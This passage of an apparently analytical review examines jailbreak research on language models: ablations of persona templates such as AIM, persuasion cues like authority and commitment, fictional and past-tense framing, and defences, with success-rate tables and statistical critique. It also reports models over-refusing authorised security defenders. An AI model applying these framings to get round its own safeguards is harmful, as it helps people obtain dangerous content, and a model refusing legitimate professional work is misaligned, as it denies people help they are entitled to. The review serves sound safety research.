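The expert who had helped with the coding then changed the components of a strong template and tested the results on GPT-3.5. Deleting the description of the character, or replacing it with another type of component, reduced success much more than changing any other component. He found the same in some other templates. This evidence is suggestive at best, because he chose the templates himself and the paper gives no figures. But the replacement test has one advantage over deletion, because it puts other text where the component was.

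### Categories, length and success

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, ran a larger test and a more systematic ablation. They collected 448 templates, partly from the same websites, and wrote 161 harmful requests. They tested samples of the template-request combinations on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2, generating five answers to each prompt.

Human annotators scored each answer from 0 to 3: 0 for a refusal, 1 for a reply with little or no useful information, 2 for a general answer and 3 for a detailed one. Yu and colleagues derive two measures from these scores. Their Jailbreak Success Rate is the share of answers that are not refusals, meaning those that score above 0. Expected Maximum Harmfulness is the highest score among the five answers to each request, averaged over the requests. If the five answers to a request score 0, 0, 1, 0 and 3, the success rate is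 40% and the maximum is 3.

| Category | Templates | Average words | Success rate | Maximum harmfulness (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised intent (such as research or a joke) | 10 | 40 | 21% | 0.71 |
| Role play | 141 | 253 | 24% | 0.83 |
| Structured response | 42 | 117 | 20% | 0.70 |
| Simulation of another AI | 218 | 359 | 27% | 0.91 |
| Combinations | 37 | 318 | 29% | 0.95 |

Role play and the simulation of another AI both give the model a persona, and together they make up 80% of the templates. Their success rates are only a few points above those of disguised intent and structured responses. They are also far below the rates Liu and colleagues report, even though Yu and colleagues count any non-refusal as a success. The two studies used different requests and sets of models, so their absolute success rates are not comparable.

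The categories with longer templates also tend to do better. Yu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 between a template's length and its success rate on ChatGPT, or 0.26 by rank, and both were statistically significant. Shen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.16, which was not significant (p = 0.257). The two results are compatible, because with the 55 templates that Shen and colleagues tested, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be significant. Their study could easily have missed a link as weak as the one Yu and colleagues found.

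A correlation of 0.21 means that length accounts for about 4% of the variation in success, and length itself may not cause even that much. Longer templates usually contain more components, and the users who wrote them may have spent longer improving them. Padding a short template with neutral text would test the effect of length directly, but neither study did this.

### Taking apart one universal template

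Four of the 448 templates worked well on all three models, with success rates above 50% and maximum harmfulness above 1.0 on average. Yu and colleagues called these universal and chose the highest-scoring one, AIM, for an ablation. In AIM, the model plays an amoral chatbot that answers questions from a character named after Niccolò Machiavelli. The researchers made ten altered versions of AIM and tested them on requests for misinformation.

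| Part changed | Altered versions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model's character name | Two ordinary names | Almost no difference |
| The user's character name | Two ordinary names | Slightly larger fall in success |
| Words stressing the persona's amorality | One mention instead of more than three | Smaller fall than with no mention |
| | No mention | Success rate falls by almost half |
| Ban on refusing | One short sentence | Smaller fall than with no ban |
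| | Removed | Success rate falls by almost half |
| Demand for detail | Replaced with a general request, or removed | Mainly lowers maximum harmfulness |

The persona's description strongly affected attack success, but its name had hardly any effect. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that many copies of DAN differed only in the character's name and performed about equally well. The name Machiavelli had a little more effect, perhaps because it suggests indifference to morality.

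The ban on refusing mattered about as much as the persona's amorality, although such bans take up few sentences in a typical role-play template. Removing either component cut success sharply, so the two were not redundant. Yu and colleagues did not remove both together, so it is unknown whether the two effects are additive.

These deletions also shortened the template, and Yu and colleagues had already found that longer templates succeed more often. Judging by their figures, though, length explains little of the fall. The standard deviation was about 40 percentage points for success rates and 317 tokens for length. With the correlation of 0.21, this implies a difference of less than 3 points per 100 tokens, whereas the deletions cut a success rate above 50% by almost half, which is more than 20 points. But this estimate comes from comparing different templates, and cutting text from one template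 might have a larger effect.

Comparing the altered versions with each other is more informative. The version with a short ban kept more of the template's success than the version with no ban, yet the two differ by only one brief sentence, so length is unlikely to explain the difference. It is less clear whether repetition helps. Yu and colleagues conclude that repeating the main demands strengthens a template, but reducing several statements to one also shortens the template. Replacing the repeated statements with neutral sentences would have separated the two effects.

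Removing the demand for detail left refusals about as rare as before but made the models' answers less harmful, so both success measures are useful.

The ablation covers only one template, AIM, and one kind of request, misinformation, which models refused least in every category of template. The researchers picked AIM because it had scored highest, and some of that lead was probably luck. This would make altered versions look slightly worse by comparison, but luck is unlikely to explain a fall of almost half.

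Yu and colleagues then tried adding components to 766 prompts that had failed to make GPT-3.5 write a fake news story. They had another model revise the prompts to stress non-refusal, demand detail and obscure sensitive content. All but 37 eventually succeeded. But each prompt could go through up to 100 rounds of revision, and the model could combine all three kinds of change, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

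### How the templates aged

These component results all come from models that are now several generations old, and the templates had begun to fail before the end of 2023. Shen and colleagues tested their main set of templates on three successive versions of GPT-3.5. The templates succeeded in 68.5% of attempts on the March version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. Bare questions succeeded about 41% of the time on all three, so by November using a template made a harmful answer much less likely than asking the question alone. The November version also refused simple arithmetic questions when they were placed inside templates that no longer worked.

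Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the templates. Rewording them raised average success to between 27% and 39%, although these figures appear to be based on several attempts per template, so part of the gain may come from retrying. Such a safeguard complicates ablation because changing a component may make a template less persuasive but also harder to recognise, and a single success rate combines the two effects.

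*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu et al., 2025) compared 17 attacks on nine models, using 160 questions from 16 prohibited categories. Three of the attacks were the top-voted human-written templates on Jailbreak Chat: AIM and two "developer mode" templates, which have the model simulate an unrestricted version of itself. A GPT-4 judge's labels matched human labels on 95% of 640 sampled answers.

| Model | AIM | Devmoderanti | Devmode v2 | Bare question |
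|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 99% | 91% | 89% | 52% |
| ChatGLM3 | 93% | 79% | 65% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99% | 73% | 53% | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 62% | 8% | 51% | 38% |
| PaLM2 | 88% | 61% | 54% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 56% | 52% | 49% |
| Llama 2 | 13% | 14% | 20% | 31% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 39% |

A model's age alone does not explain the pattern. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, was the newest model in the test, and AIM succeeded on it for every question. On all three Llama models, the templates did worse than no template. Llama 3.1 answered every question in the category on disclosing the use of AI when there was no template, but none of them inside the three templates. Chu and colleagues infer that these models react to the template as well as the question. If so, the zero success rates show that the models reject these well-known templates,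 and a persona in unfamiliar wording might have a different success rate.

The templates also failed to get past some simple filters. Prompt-Guard, a small model from Meta that screens incoming prompts, reduced the average success rate of all three to 0% across the nine models. Reminding the model to behave responsibly had little effect, lowering AIM's average only from 62% to 54%. With all eight defences combined, the human-written templates never succeeded, while PAIR and TAP, two attacks that write new prompts for each question, still reached 16% and 19%. Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, since a filter can learn to recognise a fixed text more easily than a stream of new ones. Their measures do not include how often the filters would block harmless role-play. That could be a real problem, because Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreak templates closely resemble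 ordinary prompts for games and stories.

Chu and colleagues also repeated their tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks from January to August 2024. The human-written templates largely stopped working on GPT-3.5 when OpenAI switched users to a new version in mid-February. Their success on GPT-4, which stayed on its June 2023 version, changed little.

Researchers still test models with the old templates. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark based on US crimes, includes DAN among its attacks. The evaluation suite *aiXamine* (2026) gives indirect evidence of how such templates might perform against newer models. On its "Jailbroken" set of attacks, where 100 means full resistance, Claude 4.5 scores 99.5, GPT-5 98.8 and Gemini 3 94.9, compared with 84.2 for the older GPT-4o. The set shares its name with the paper by Wei and colleagues, which used mostly prompts without role-play, so high scores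 may not reflect resistance to personas. They also do not show general resistance to jailbreaks, since Claude 4.5 scores 96 against PAIR, GPT-5 75 and Gemini 3 only 20.

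## Claims of authority and other persuasion

An authority claim changes who seems to be making or approving the request. It differs from role-play, which changes who the model is supposed to be, and from privilege escalation, in which the attacker tells the model that its restrictions no longer apply. An experimenter can test an authority claim by swapping one named person for another and keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

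*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), an experiment from the University of Pennsylvania, tested seven principles of persuasion on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. One of the researchers, the psychologist Robert Cialdini, is known for describing these principles in persuasion between people. The team asked the model to insult the user and to explain how to synthesise lidocaine, a common local anaesthetic.

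For each combination of principle and request, the researchers wrote a treatment prompt that used the principle and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that did not. In the authority pair, the user says someone promised that the model would help. That person is a world-famous AI developer in the treatment and an unknown man who knows nothing about AI in the control. They ran each of the 28 prompts 1,000 times on GPT-4o mini and used the same model to judge whether each answer complied.

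| Principle | What the treatment adds | Insult: control → treatment | Lidocaine: control → treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous expert's assurance | 31.9% → 72.4% | 4.7% → 95.2% |
| Commitment | A milder request, already granted | 18.8% → 100.0% | 0.7% → 100.0% |
| Liking | Praise for the model | 28.3% → 49.6% | 99.9% → 99.6% |
| Reciprocity | A larger favour by the user | 12.2% → 22.5% | 85.4% → 92.3% |
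| Scarcity | A time limit | 13.2% → 85.1% | 47.9% → 77.0% |
| Social proof | A report that most models complied | 90.4% → 95.8% | 1.0% → 17.5% |
| Unity | A sense of being family | 2.1% → 46.5% | 29.6% → 54.2% |
| Average | | 28.1% → 67.4% | 38.5% → 76.5% |

The authority claim raised compliance by 40.5 points for the insult and 90.5 points for lidocaine. With 1,000 conversations per prompt, chance cannot explain gaps this large. The authority control did not create the gaps by lowering compliance, since it got more compliance than the bare request, which was the control for commitment (31.9% against 18.8% for the insult, and 4.7% against 0.7% for lidocaine).

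None of the seven control prompts was meant to persuade, yet compliance with the lidocaine request ranged from 0.7% to 99.9% across them. The 99.9% came from a prompt that praises human beings and then asks for a favour. Incidental wording therefore changed this model's compliance about as much as any principle did. Each principle had only one wording per request. The 1,000 repetitions measure the effect of that wording precisely, but another wording might have had a very different effect. Meincke and colleagues therefore warn against using the results to rank the principles.

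### How far the result extends

Both requests were mild. Insulting a user who asks for it harms nobody, and GPT-4o mini complied with a third of the control prompts. A cue that changes a borderline decision may have no effect on a request that the model firmly refuses. The judge also checked only whether the model had done what the user wanted, not whether the chemistry was correct. The experiment therefore measures willingness to answer and gives little evidence about access to dangerous information.

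The gains were smaller in a broader test of 70,000 conversations, which used three other insults and two other medicines. Average compliance rose from 22% to 51%. Commitment remained the most reliable principle, but the ranking of the others varied by request.

A pilot with the larger GPT-4o covered 49 combinations of principle and request. The model always complied with the control in 12 of these and never complied with the control or the persuasive version in 10. In the other 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%. Including the 22 excluded combinations would reduce the average gain from 10 percentage points to at most 6.

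Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) then ran a larger study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, on three newer models that reason before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked the models how to synthesize six controlled substances, including an opioid and an anabolic steroid. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt version, for a total of 126,000.

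| Principle | Control | Treatment | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Average | 35.3% | 51.3% | 16 |

All 21 pairings of a model with a principle showed a gain, and 19 of the gains were statistically significant. These requests were more serious than the earlier ones but still borderline, because the researchers had chosen them after a pilot, from substances that the models neither always refused nor always helped with. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), an article based on an interview with the researchers, explains that the percentages also include partial answers. A partial answer might name the chemicals but leave out quantities or temperatures.

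The average gain fell from 39 points in the first study to 16. Meincke and colleagues attribute the fall to the older model's weakness and to the easier request for an insult. The insult request cannot explain the fall, because the first study's gain for lidocaine alone was 38 points. Newer models may well be harder to persuade, but the substances, the prompts and the grading also changed between the studies.

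The researchers told Dolan that newer models comply much less when they detect a persuasion tactic, so they had to make their cues subtler. The 16-point gain is an average for prompts adapted to these models. An obvious appeal might have no effect or reduce compliance.

The new authority test has a tighter control. Both versions cast the model as a chemistry student in a scene with a famous scientist and a stranger, and only the person who asks the question changes. Nobody claims that the real user has any credentials, so the 10-point difference measures the effect of a fictional character's standing rather than the user's.

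The unity test uses a similar scene, in which the question comes from either a stranger or the student's sister. The two controls have nearly the same compliance rate (25% and 23%), so the treatments are roughly comparable. Compliance reached 45% with the sister and 35% with the scientist, although the sister has no professional standing. *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, from Knowledge at Wharton, reports that the sister raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance on the steroid question from 6% to 66%. Deference to expertise is therefore only one possible explanation for the authority result, since the models may just comply less when a stranger asks.

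Commitment had the largest gain and the weakest control. In the treatment, the model has already answered a question about a related compound, while the control is a single question with nothing before it. The earlier answer may create something like consistency pressure, but it also gives the model an example to continue, much as a prefilled opening does. A control with an unrelated question and answer would help separate these two effects.

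### An earlier survey of forty techniques

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of testing persuasion on models by technique in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. Drawing on social science, they listed 40 techniques under 13 strategies. Three techniques rely on credibility: expert endorsement, authority endorsement, and testimony from an ordinary person. Inventing credentials falls under a different strategy, deception.

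Zeng and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 to rewrite harmful requests using a given persuasion technique. They applied all 40 techniques to 42 requests from 14 risk categories, with 20 rewritings each, and sent the resulting 33,600 prompts to GPT-3.5, which blocked the original requests. A prompt counted as successful only if a GPT-4 judge scored the answer 5 out of 5 for harmfulness.

Logical appeal and endorsement by an authority were among the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60% in some risk categories. Threats were generally less effective. The ranking of techniques also varied by subject. Logical appeal worked well for unauthorised legal advice but less well for political campaigning, and appeals to negative emotions showed the reverse pattern.

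These rates come from rewritten prompts, and rewriting can change the request as well as the argument for it. A logical appeal may turn a blunt demand into a more general question, which a model might answer even without the appeal. The researchers used no matched control to rule this out. Each rate for a technique in a risk category also rests on only three original requests, however many times the researchers rewrote them.

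A second experiment went through all 40 techniques up to three times for each of 50 requests, stopping at the first success. The attack succeeded for 68% of requests on Llama-2, 86% on GPT-3.5 and 88% on GPT-4. Because each request got up to 120 attempts, these totals are a poor measure of how well a typical persuasive prompt works. With 120 independent attempts that each succeeded just under 2% of the time, at least one would succeed for 88% of requests.

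The same procedure never succeeded on two Claude models from 2023. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's use of AI feedback in training may be the reason, but they did not test this. They also suggest that more capable models may be easier to persuade. However, the results for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differed by one request after three rounds, and Meincke and colleagues later found a smaller gain on GPT-4o than on GPT-4o mini.

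### Removing appeals to legitimacy

Unlike the experiments so far, which add persuasion to a request, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Script, Set the Stage*, removed it from a much more elaborate attack called Blueprint. Blueprint has up to four turns to extract an answer. At each turn, an attacking model selects from 18 persuasive factors, invents or updates a situation that explains the request, and writes a new message based on the target's earlier replies. A search procedure tries up to 24 strategies per request and favours those that score well.

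Blueprint has no fixed text into which a user could insert another request, so it is not a jailbreak template. Its success rate reflects the best result of a search.

The researchers sorted the factors into five families and removed one family at a time. They also removed the module that invents the situation. The target was GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI. The test had 80 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 1.25 percentage points.

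| Version of the attack | Successes out of 80 | Success rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 60 | 75.0% | |
| Without task and capability | 45 | 56.2% | −18.8 |
| Without reward | 46 | 57.5% | −17.5 |
| Without relational appeals | 57 | 71.2% | −3.8 |
| Without pressure | 57 | 71.2% | −3.8 |
| Without legitimacy and norms | 62 | 77.5% | +2.5 |
| Without the invented situation | 55 | 68.8% | −6.2 |

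Authority is one of five factors in the legitimacy family, along with social proof, appeals to procedure, shared values and accepted norms. Factors in the task and capability family make the request concrete and narrow, and assure the model that it can do the task. The reward family has one factor, which stresses an immediate benefit.

Assuming the runs are independent, the standard error of each change is about 7 points. Chance would produce gaps as large as the two biggest falls about 1% and 2% of the time. But testing five families gives five chances of a false positive, and a standard correction for this raises the figures to about 6% and 9%. The two falls are probably real, though not firmly established. They differ by only one request, so it is unclear which family matters more. Every version was tested on the same 80 requests, so comparing the results request by request could be more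 sensitive.

The other changes could easily be noise. Removing the appeal to legitimacy led to two more successful attacks, but the 95% interval for its effect on the success rate runs from a fall of about 11 points to a rise of about 16. This is too little evidence to support Chen and colleagues' suggestion that some appeals to legitimacy backfire. In a separate test of defences, the full attack scored 70.0% on GLM-4.7, 5 points different from its earlier result.

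Removing the legitimacy family also did not remove all claims of standing, because the module that invents the situation still gave the requester a job and a professional reason for asking. Any authority claim in the selected factors may therefore have been redundant, like overlapping template components that can be removed with little effect. The search could also compensate for a missing family by relying on others. Without task and capability, it tried an average of 12.9 strategies per request, compared with 9.1 for the full attack.

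For the same reasons, the result does not contradict the Pennsylvania experiment. An expert's assurance can have a large effect on a short, bare request but add nothing to an attack that already describes a professional setting in detail.

Chen and colleagues also compared attempts that used a family at a given turn with attempts that did not. On GLM-4.7, attempts with a legitimacy appeal at the third turn were 37 points more likely to succeed eventually, even though removing that family did not measurably reduce success. Early use of reward was associated with a 41-point lower success rate on another model, GPT-OSS-120B, but a 13-point higher rate on GLM-4.7. These comparisons are observational, since the search did not assign factors at random, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the associations partly reflect which requests were easier to begin with.

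### When the claim is true

In jailbreak experiments, the authority claim is false or irrelevant, so a model that changes its answer because of the claim has made a mistake. For instance, an AI developer's assurance has no bearing on whether someone should receive instructions for synthesizing a drug. But many people who state their profession are telling the truth, and sometimes their profession should affect the answer. For example, someone defending a network has good reason to ask how a piece of malware works.

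Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, examined 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from people with permission to do the work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, all released in 2024, refused 12.2% of them. The models refused 21.8% of requests that contained a sign of authorisation, such as a mention of the competition or the defending team, and 11.6% of those that did not.

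Some of this difference may arise because people are more likely to explain their role when a question sounds suspicious. The study also identified signs of authorisation by keywords, some of which, such as "our network", are hardly claims of authority. The overall rates imply that only about 140 requests contained any of these keywords. Campbell and colleagues stress that the refusal rate reached 50.0% when requests combined a sign of authorisation with attack vocabulary, but their percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests.

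They therefore had a model reword the requests to remove the signs of authorisation, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence because the tasks stayed the same. However, they describe rewording prompts that a model had already refused. Some of those would probably have been answered on a second try without any change, and the researchers do not report rerunning the original wording. Their automatic detector also overcounted refusals, labelling 50% of a sample as refusals where human readers found 35%.

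Campbell and colleagues suggest that mentioning permission may alert the model that a request is sensitive, or that the model may have learned to associate such statements with jailbreaks. Neither explanation has been tested, and the effect may not be general. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) told four models in 400 runs that they were conducting an authorised security test. No refusal persisted after the claim was repeated once, but the study had no runs without the claim for comparison.

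Distrusting a claim of permission can be reasonable even when most people who make it are honest. In an invented example, 1% of people asking a certain kind of question are attackers, and 60% of attackers but only 6% of honest users say they are authorised. Out of 10,000 people, 60 attackers and 594 honest users make the claim. A person who makes it is therefore about 9% likely to be an attacker, compared with 1% of everyone asking, so the claim is a warning sign. But a model that refused everyone who made it would turn away about ten honest users for every attacker, and attackers could stop making the claim.

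Better judgement by the model cannot fully solve this, because a true claim and a false one may be worded identically, and a model that sees only the text has to treat them alike. It can still consider whether the stated role is relevant and how much harm would result if the claim were false. For example, it can give someone who claims to be a defender more benefit of the doubt when they ask for help reading a log file than when they ask it to write an attack. Campbell and colleagues note that real security teams work with permissions that are tied to roles and open to audit. A developer would have to verify credentials outside the conversation before the model could give them more weight than this.

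If every request in a test of authority claims is harmful, the test can't distinguish an ideal model from one that wrongly refuses real professionals, because both ignore the credentials. To tell them apart, researchers need requests that a model should answer for a professional, each sent with and without the claim.

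## Fictional, hypothetical and past-tense framing

A user can distance a harmful request from the real world by presenting it as part of a novel, a hypothetical case or history. In user-written templates, such a frame usually comes with a persona and rules about the answer. To isolate its effect, several research groups have applied frames to short requests with little or no other text, whereas Chowdhury and colleagues test a scenario inside a full role-play template.

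### Twelve rewritings of the same requests

Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Jailbreaking*, compared fiction with eleven other ways of rewriting a request. They had a language model rewrite each of the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, in all twelve ways, then sent the rewritten requests to DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo.

An answer counted as a success only if one classifier, a model prompted with OpenAI's usage policies, labeled it unsafe and a second classified it as doing what the original request asked. The second check is especially important for fiction, because a model may respond with a grim scene that contains nothing usable. The first classifier agreed with existing labels on 94% of 10,798 texts, but the researchers report no similar test of the second.

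| Rewriting | What it does | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Sets the request in a story | 63.1% | 69.9% | 46.6% |
| False premise | Asserts that the request is acceptable | 16.3% | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| Fallacious argument | Argues that answering is the lesser evil | 14.4% | 12.2% | 13.9% |
| Privilege escalation | Tells the model it has special access | 12.9% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
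| Role-play | Gives the model a role | 8.3% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Examples | Shows requests with compliant answers | 7.7% | 19.2% | 2.8% |
| Text completion | Starts a text for the model to finish | 6.7% | 15.5% | 1.7% |
| Translation | Uses another language | 6.2% | 24.4% | 4.4% |
| Encryption | Encodes the request | 4.0% | 17.6% | 0.4% |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the request | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Instruction override | Tells the model to ignore earlier instructions | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
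| Obfuscation | Inserts stray symbols | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Fiction succeeded far more often than any other rewriting. Its lead over role-play was 55 percentage points on DeepSeek, 67 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45 on GPT-4 Turbo. Each rate is based on about 500 requests, so its standard error is at most about 2 points, and chance cannot explain such large gaps. The other eleven rewritings had average success rates of 7%, 10% and 3% on the three models, respectively.

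The study gives no success rates for unaltered requests. The closest baseline is paraphrasing, which changes the words but adds no frame, and it succeeded at most 2.9% of the time. Rewording by a language model is therefore not enough to explain the success of fictional framing.

Liu and colleagues had grouped the character the model plays and the situation around the request together as "pretending", but these results separate them. The situation mattered much more on these three models. However, the role-play rewriting gives the model only a brief role, such as a professional with a task. The low rates may therefore not extend to elaborate personas like AIM's, whose description mattered a great deal in the ablation by Yu and colleagues.

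### Rewriting a request twice

Bugnot and colleagues then tested the rewritings in pairs. The rewriting model applied one to the original request and the other to the result. The order can matter, so twelve rewritings make 12 × 11 = 132 pairs. A pair counted as successful if it met two criteria.

The first criterion, completeness, requires both rewritings to be recognisable in the final prompt, because the second often erases the first. Most pairs that began with obfuscation never produced a complete prompt, whereas pairs with a false premise kept both rewritings in about 420 of the 520 prompts on average. Model classifiers made these decisions and matched the researchers' hand labels on about 92% of 266 prompts.

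The second criterion, validity, requires the pair to succeed more often than either member alone:

rate of A then B > the higher of rate of A and rate of B

For each model, the researchers also dropped the pairs with fewer complete prompts than the median, since a success rate based on a handful of prompts is unreliable.

Only 5% to 14% of the 132 pairs (roughly 7 to 18) met both criteria, depending on the model. The median rule had already excluded about half of the pairs, so those that met both criteria made up 10% to 28% of the pairs that could have qualified. No pair beat both of its members on all three models. For example, several pairs that ended with examples of compliant answers qualified on DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4 Turbo.

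The validity criterion is easier for some pairs to meet than for others. If two rewritings never succeed alone, one success together is enough to qualify, and that could easily be luck. A pair that includes fiction has to exceed a success rate of 46.6% to 69.9%. The pair's rate also covers only the complete prompts, while each member's rate covers the whole benchmark. If requests that stay complete after two rewritings are easier or harder than average, the pair's rate will be higher or lower for reasons unrelated to how its members combine. Calculating all three rates on the same requests would remove this problem.

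A pair can also be valid without having a positive interaction. Suppose a model refuses every bare request, two rewritings each succeed 15% of the time, and together they succeed 20% of the time. The pair is valid, but its interaction is −10 points because adding the two separate rates would give 30%. A pair that is not valid almost always has a zero or negative interaction, unless its weaker member does worse than the bare request. Most of these pairs therefore succeeded less often than adding their members' separate effects would predict.

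### Why fiction looks like an amplifier

Adding fiction after another rewriting often raised the success rate above that of the first rewriting alone, which is why Bugnot and colleagues call fiction a "contextual amplifier." But fiction alone succeeded more often than these pairs, and generally more often than pairs that began with fiction.

Both can be true. Suppose, for example, that a false premise alone succeeds 10% of the time, fiction alone 60%, and the two together 40%. Adding fiction to the false premise raises success by 30 points, while adding the false premise to fiction lowers it by 20. Calling fiction an amplifier describes only the first comparison. A simpler description is that fiction works and the other rewriting makes it less effective.

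The paper is somewhat inconsistent on this point. Its discussion lists fiction followed by a false premise among the combinations whose components reinforce each other, and one table marks the reverse order as a gain on all three models. The table fits the main finding only if gains are measured against the weaker component of each pair.

Bugnot and colleagues do not test why the second rewriting hurts. A dubious argument or a claim of special access may alert the model to a request it would have answered inside a plain story. Two rounds of rewriting may also move the prompt so far from the original request that the answer fails the fidelity check. The completeness rule could also contribute, because it excludes prompts in which the story leaves no trace of the first rewriting, and those prompts closely resemble fiction alone.

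The rewriting model also never adjusted the wording to make the two parts fit together, as someone designing a template would. The low share of successful pairs is therefore weak evidence about how well deliberately designed combinations work.

### How much of the effect comes from the story

As in the persuasion tests by Zeng and colleagues, the rewriting may change more than the frame. A language model that turns an instruction into a story can also use milder words, give a character a good reason for wanting the information, or make a vague request more specific. A cleaner test would keep the wording of the request the same and place it in either a fictional or a factual passage of similar length.

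Another limit is that Bugnot and colleagues deliberately picked models that refuse direct requests but still comply with some simple rewritings, because otherwise they would have had few interactions to measure. The measured success rates are probably higher than they would be on newer models. *JailMeter* (2026), which ran 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, found that success generally fell on more recent releases.

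Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, tested two scenario frames and a past-tense rewriting on 11 models with 100 harmful requests. One frame presents the request as research for a novel, the other as preparation of security training material. The results give some indication of how well fictional framing works on later models. The table lists seven of the models and the average for all 11.

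| Model | Novel writing | Security training | Past tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 0% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 26% | 24% | 45% |
| o3 | 1% | 2% | 61% |
| o4-mini | 3% | 5% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 11% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56% | 21% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88% | 35% | 35% |
| Average of 11 models | 54% | 16% | 57% |

The GPT-4 judge in this study counted a response as a success if it contained any information that someone could plausibly misuse, even if the information was wrong or impractical, so the absolute rates are probably too high. The differences between columns are more informative. Fiction had a much higher average success rate than the professional frame, which suggests that adding context to a request is not enough on its own. On GPT-5, however, the two rates were about equal.

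Fictional and past-tense framing have similar average success rates but succeed on different models, so success with one kind of distancing is a poor predictor of success with another. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 almost never answered the novel-writing prompts but answered 61% of the past-tense ones. DeepSeek-V3 showed the opposite pattern.

Xu and colleagues also had a second copy of each model screen the prompts for harmful motives. As a screener, o3 let through 1% of the novel-writing prompts and 86% of the past-tense ones, consistent with how it responded to them. It apparently treats a request for a novel as suspicious and a question about the past as ordinary.

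### Past tense against future tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) introduced the past-tense rewriting in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn 100 harmful requests into questions about how people did such things in the past. They made up to 20 attempts per request, each with a new rewriting, and counted a request as a success if a GPT-4 judge gave any of the answers the highest harmfulness score.

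A second experiment used questions about the future instead. Like the past-tense version, this control rewords the request, makes it less immediate and allows 20 attempts, so it helps show how much the past tense itself contributes.

| Model | Direct request | Future tense | Past tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 11% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 5% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 25% | 74% |
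| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 59% | 74% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 39% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 61% | 88% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 94% | 98% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 45% | 84% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 56% | 78% |

The past tense did better than the future tense on every model. Averaged over the ten, success rose from 4% for direct requests to 44% in the future tense and 74% in the past tense, so more than half of the total gain did not require the past tense. Some of that portion may come from asking a question instead of giving an order, and some from the repeated attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the clearest exception, since the future tense raised success by only 5 points. The appendix repeats the past-tense rewriting instructions where the future-tense ones should be, which makes it harder to judge how closely the two versions match.

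Retrying explains only part of the past-tense result. On GPT-4o, a single past-tense attempt succeeded on 57% of requests, compared with 1% for direct requests. If all requests had been equally vulnerable, 20 attempts would have succeeded on nearly every one. They succeeded on 88%, so some requests kept failing however often the researchers reworded them. Success was lower for harassment, disinformation and sexual content than for hacking or fraud. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the first three categories contain more conspicuous words, which a model can detect in any tense.

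The measured success rates also depend on the judge. With Llama-3 70B as the judge instead of GPT-4, the past-tense rate on GPT-4o fell from 88% to 65% and the future-tense rate from 61% to 47%. The past tense still had the higher rate, but the gap narrowed from 27 points to 18.

To test whether missing training examples caused the weakness, Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal. They mixed these with ordinary conversations and evaluated the model on the other 50 requests. Past-tense success fell from 74% to 24% when refusals made up 2% of the mixture, and to zero when they made up 5%.

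This is what mismatched generalization predicts. But the model also refused more harmless requests on sensitive subjects, up from 3% before the extra training to 6% with the 2% mixture and 22% with the 5% mixture. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a general reluctance to answer.

In successful attacks on o1, summaries of the model's reasoning often described the question as potentially harmful but acceptable because it was historical. A model that reasons this way has noticed the danger but judges it to be smaller. Training on past-tense refusals could correct either that judgement or a failure to notice the danger, so the training experiment does not distinguish between them.

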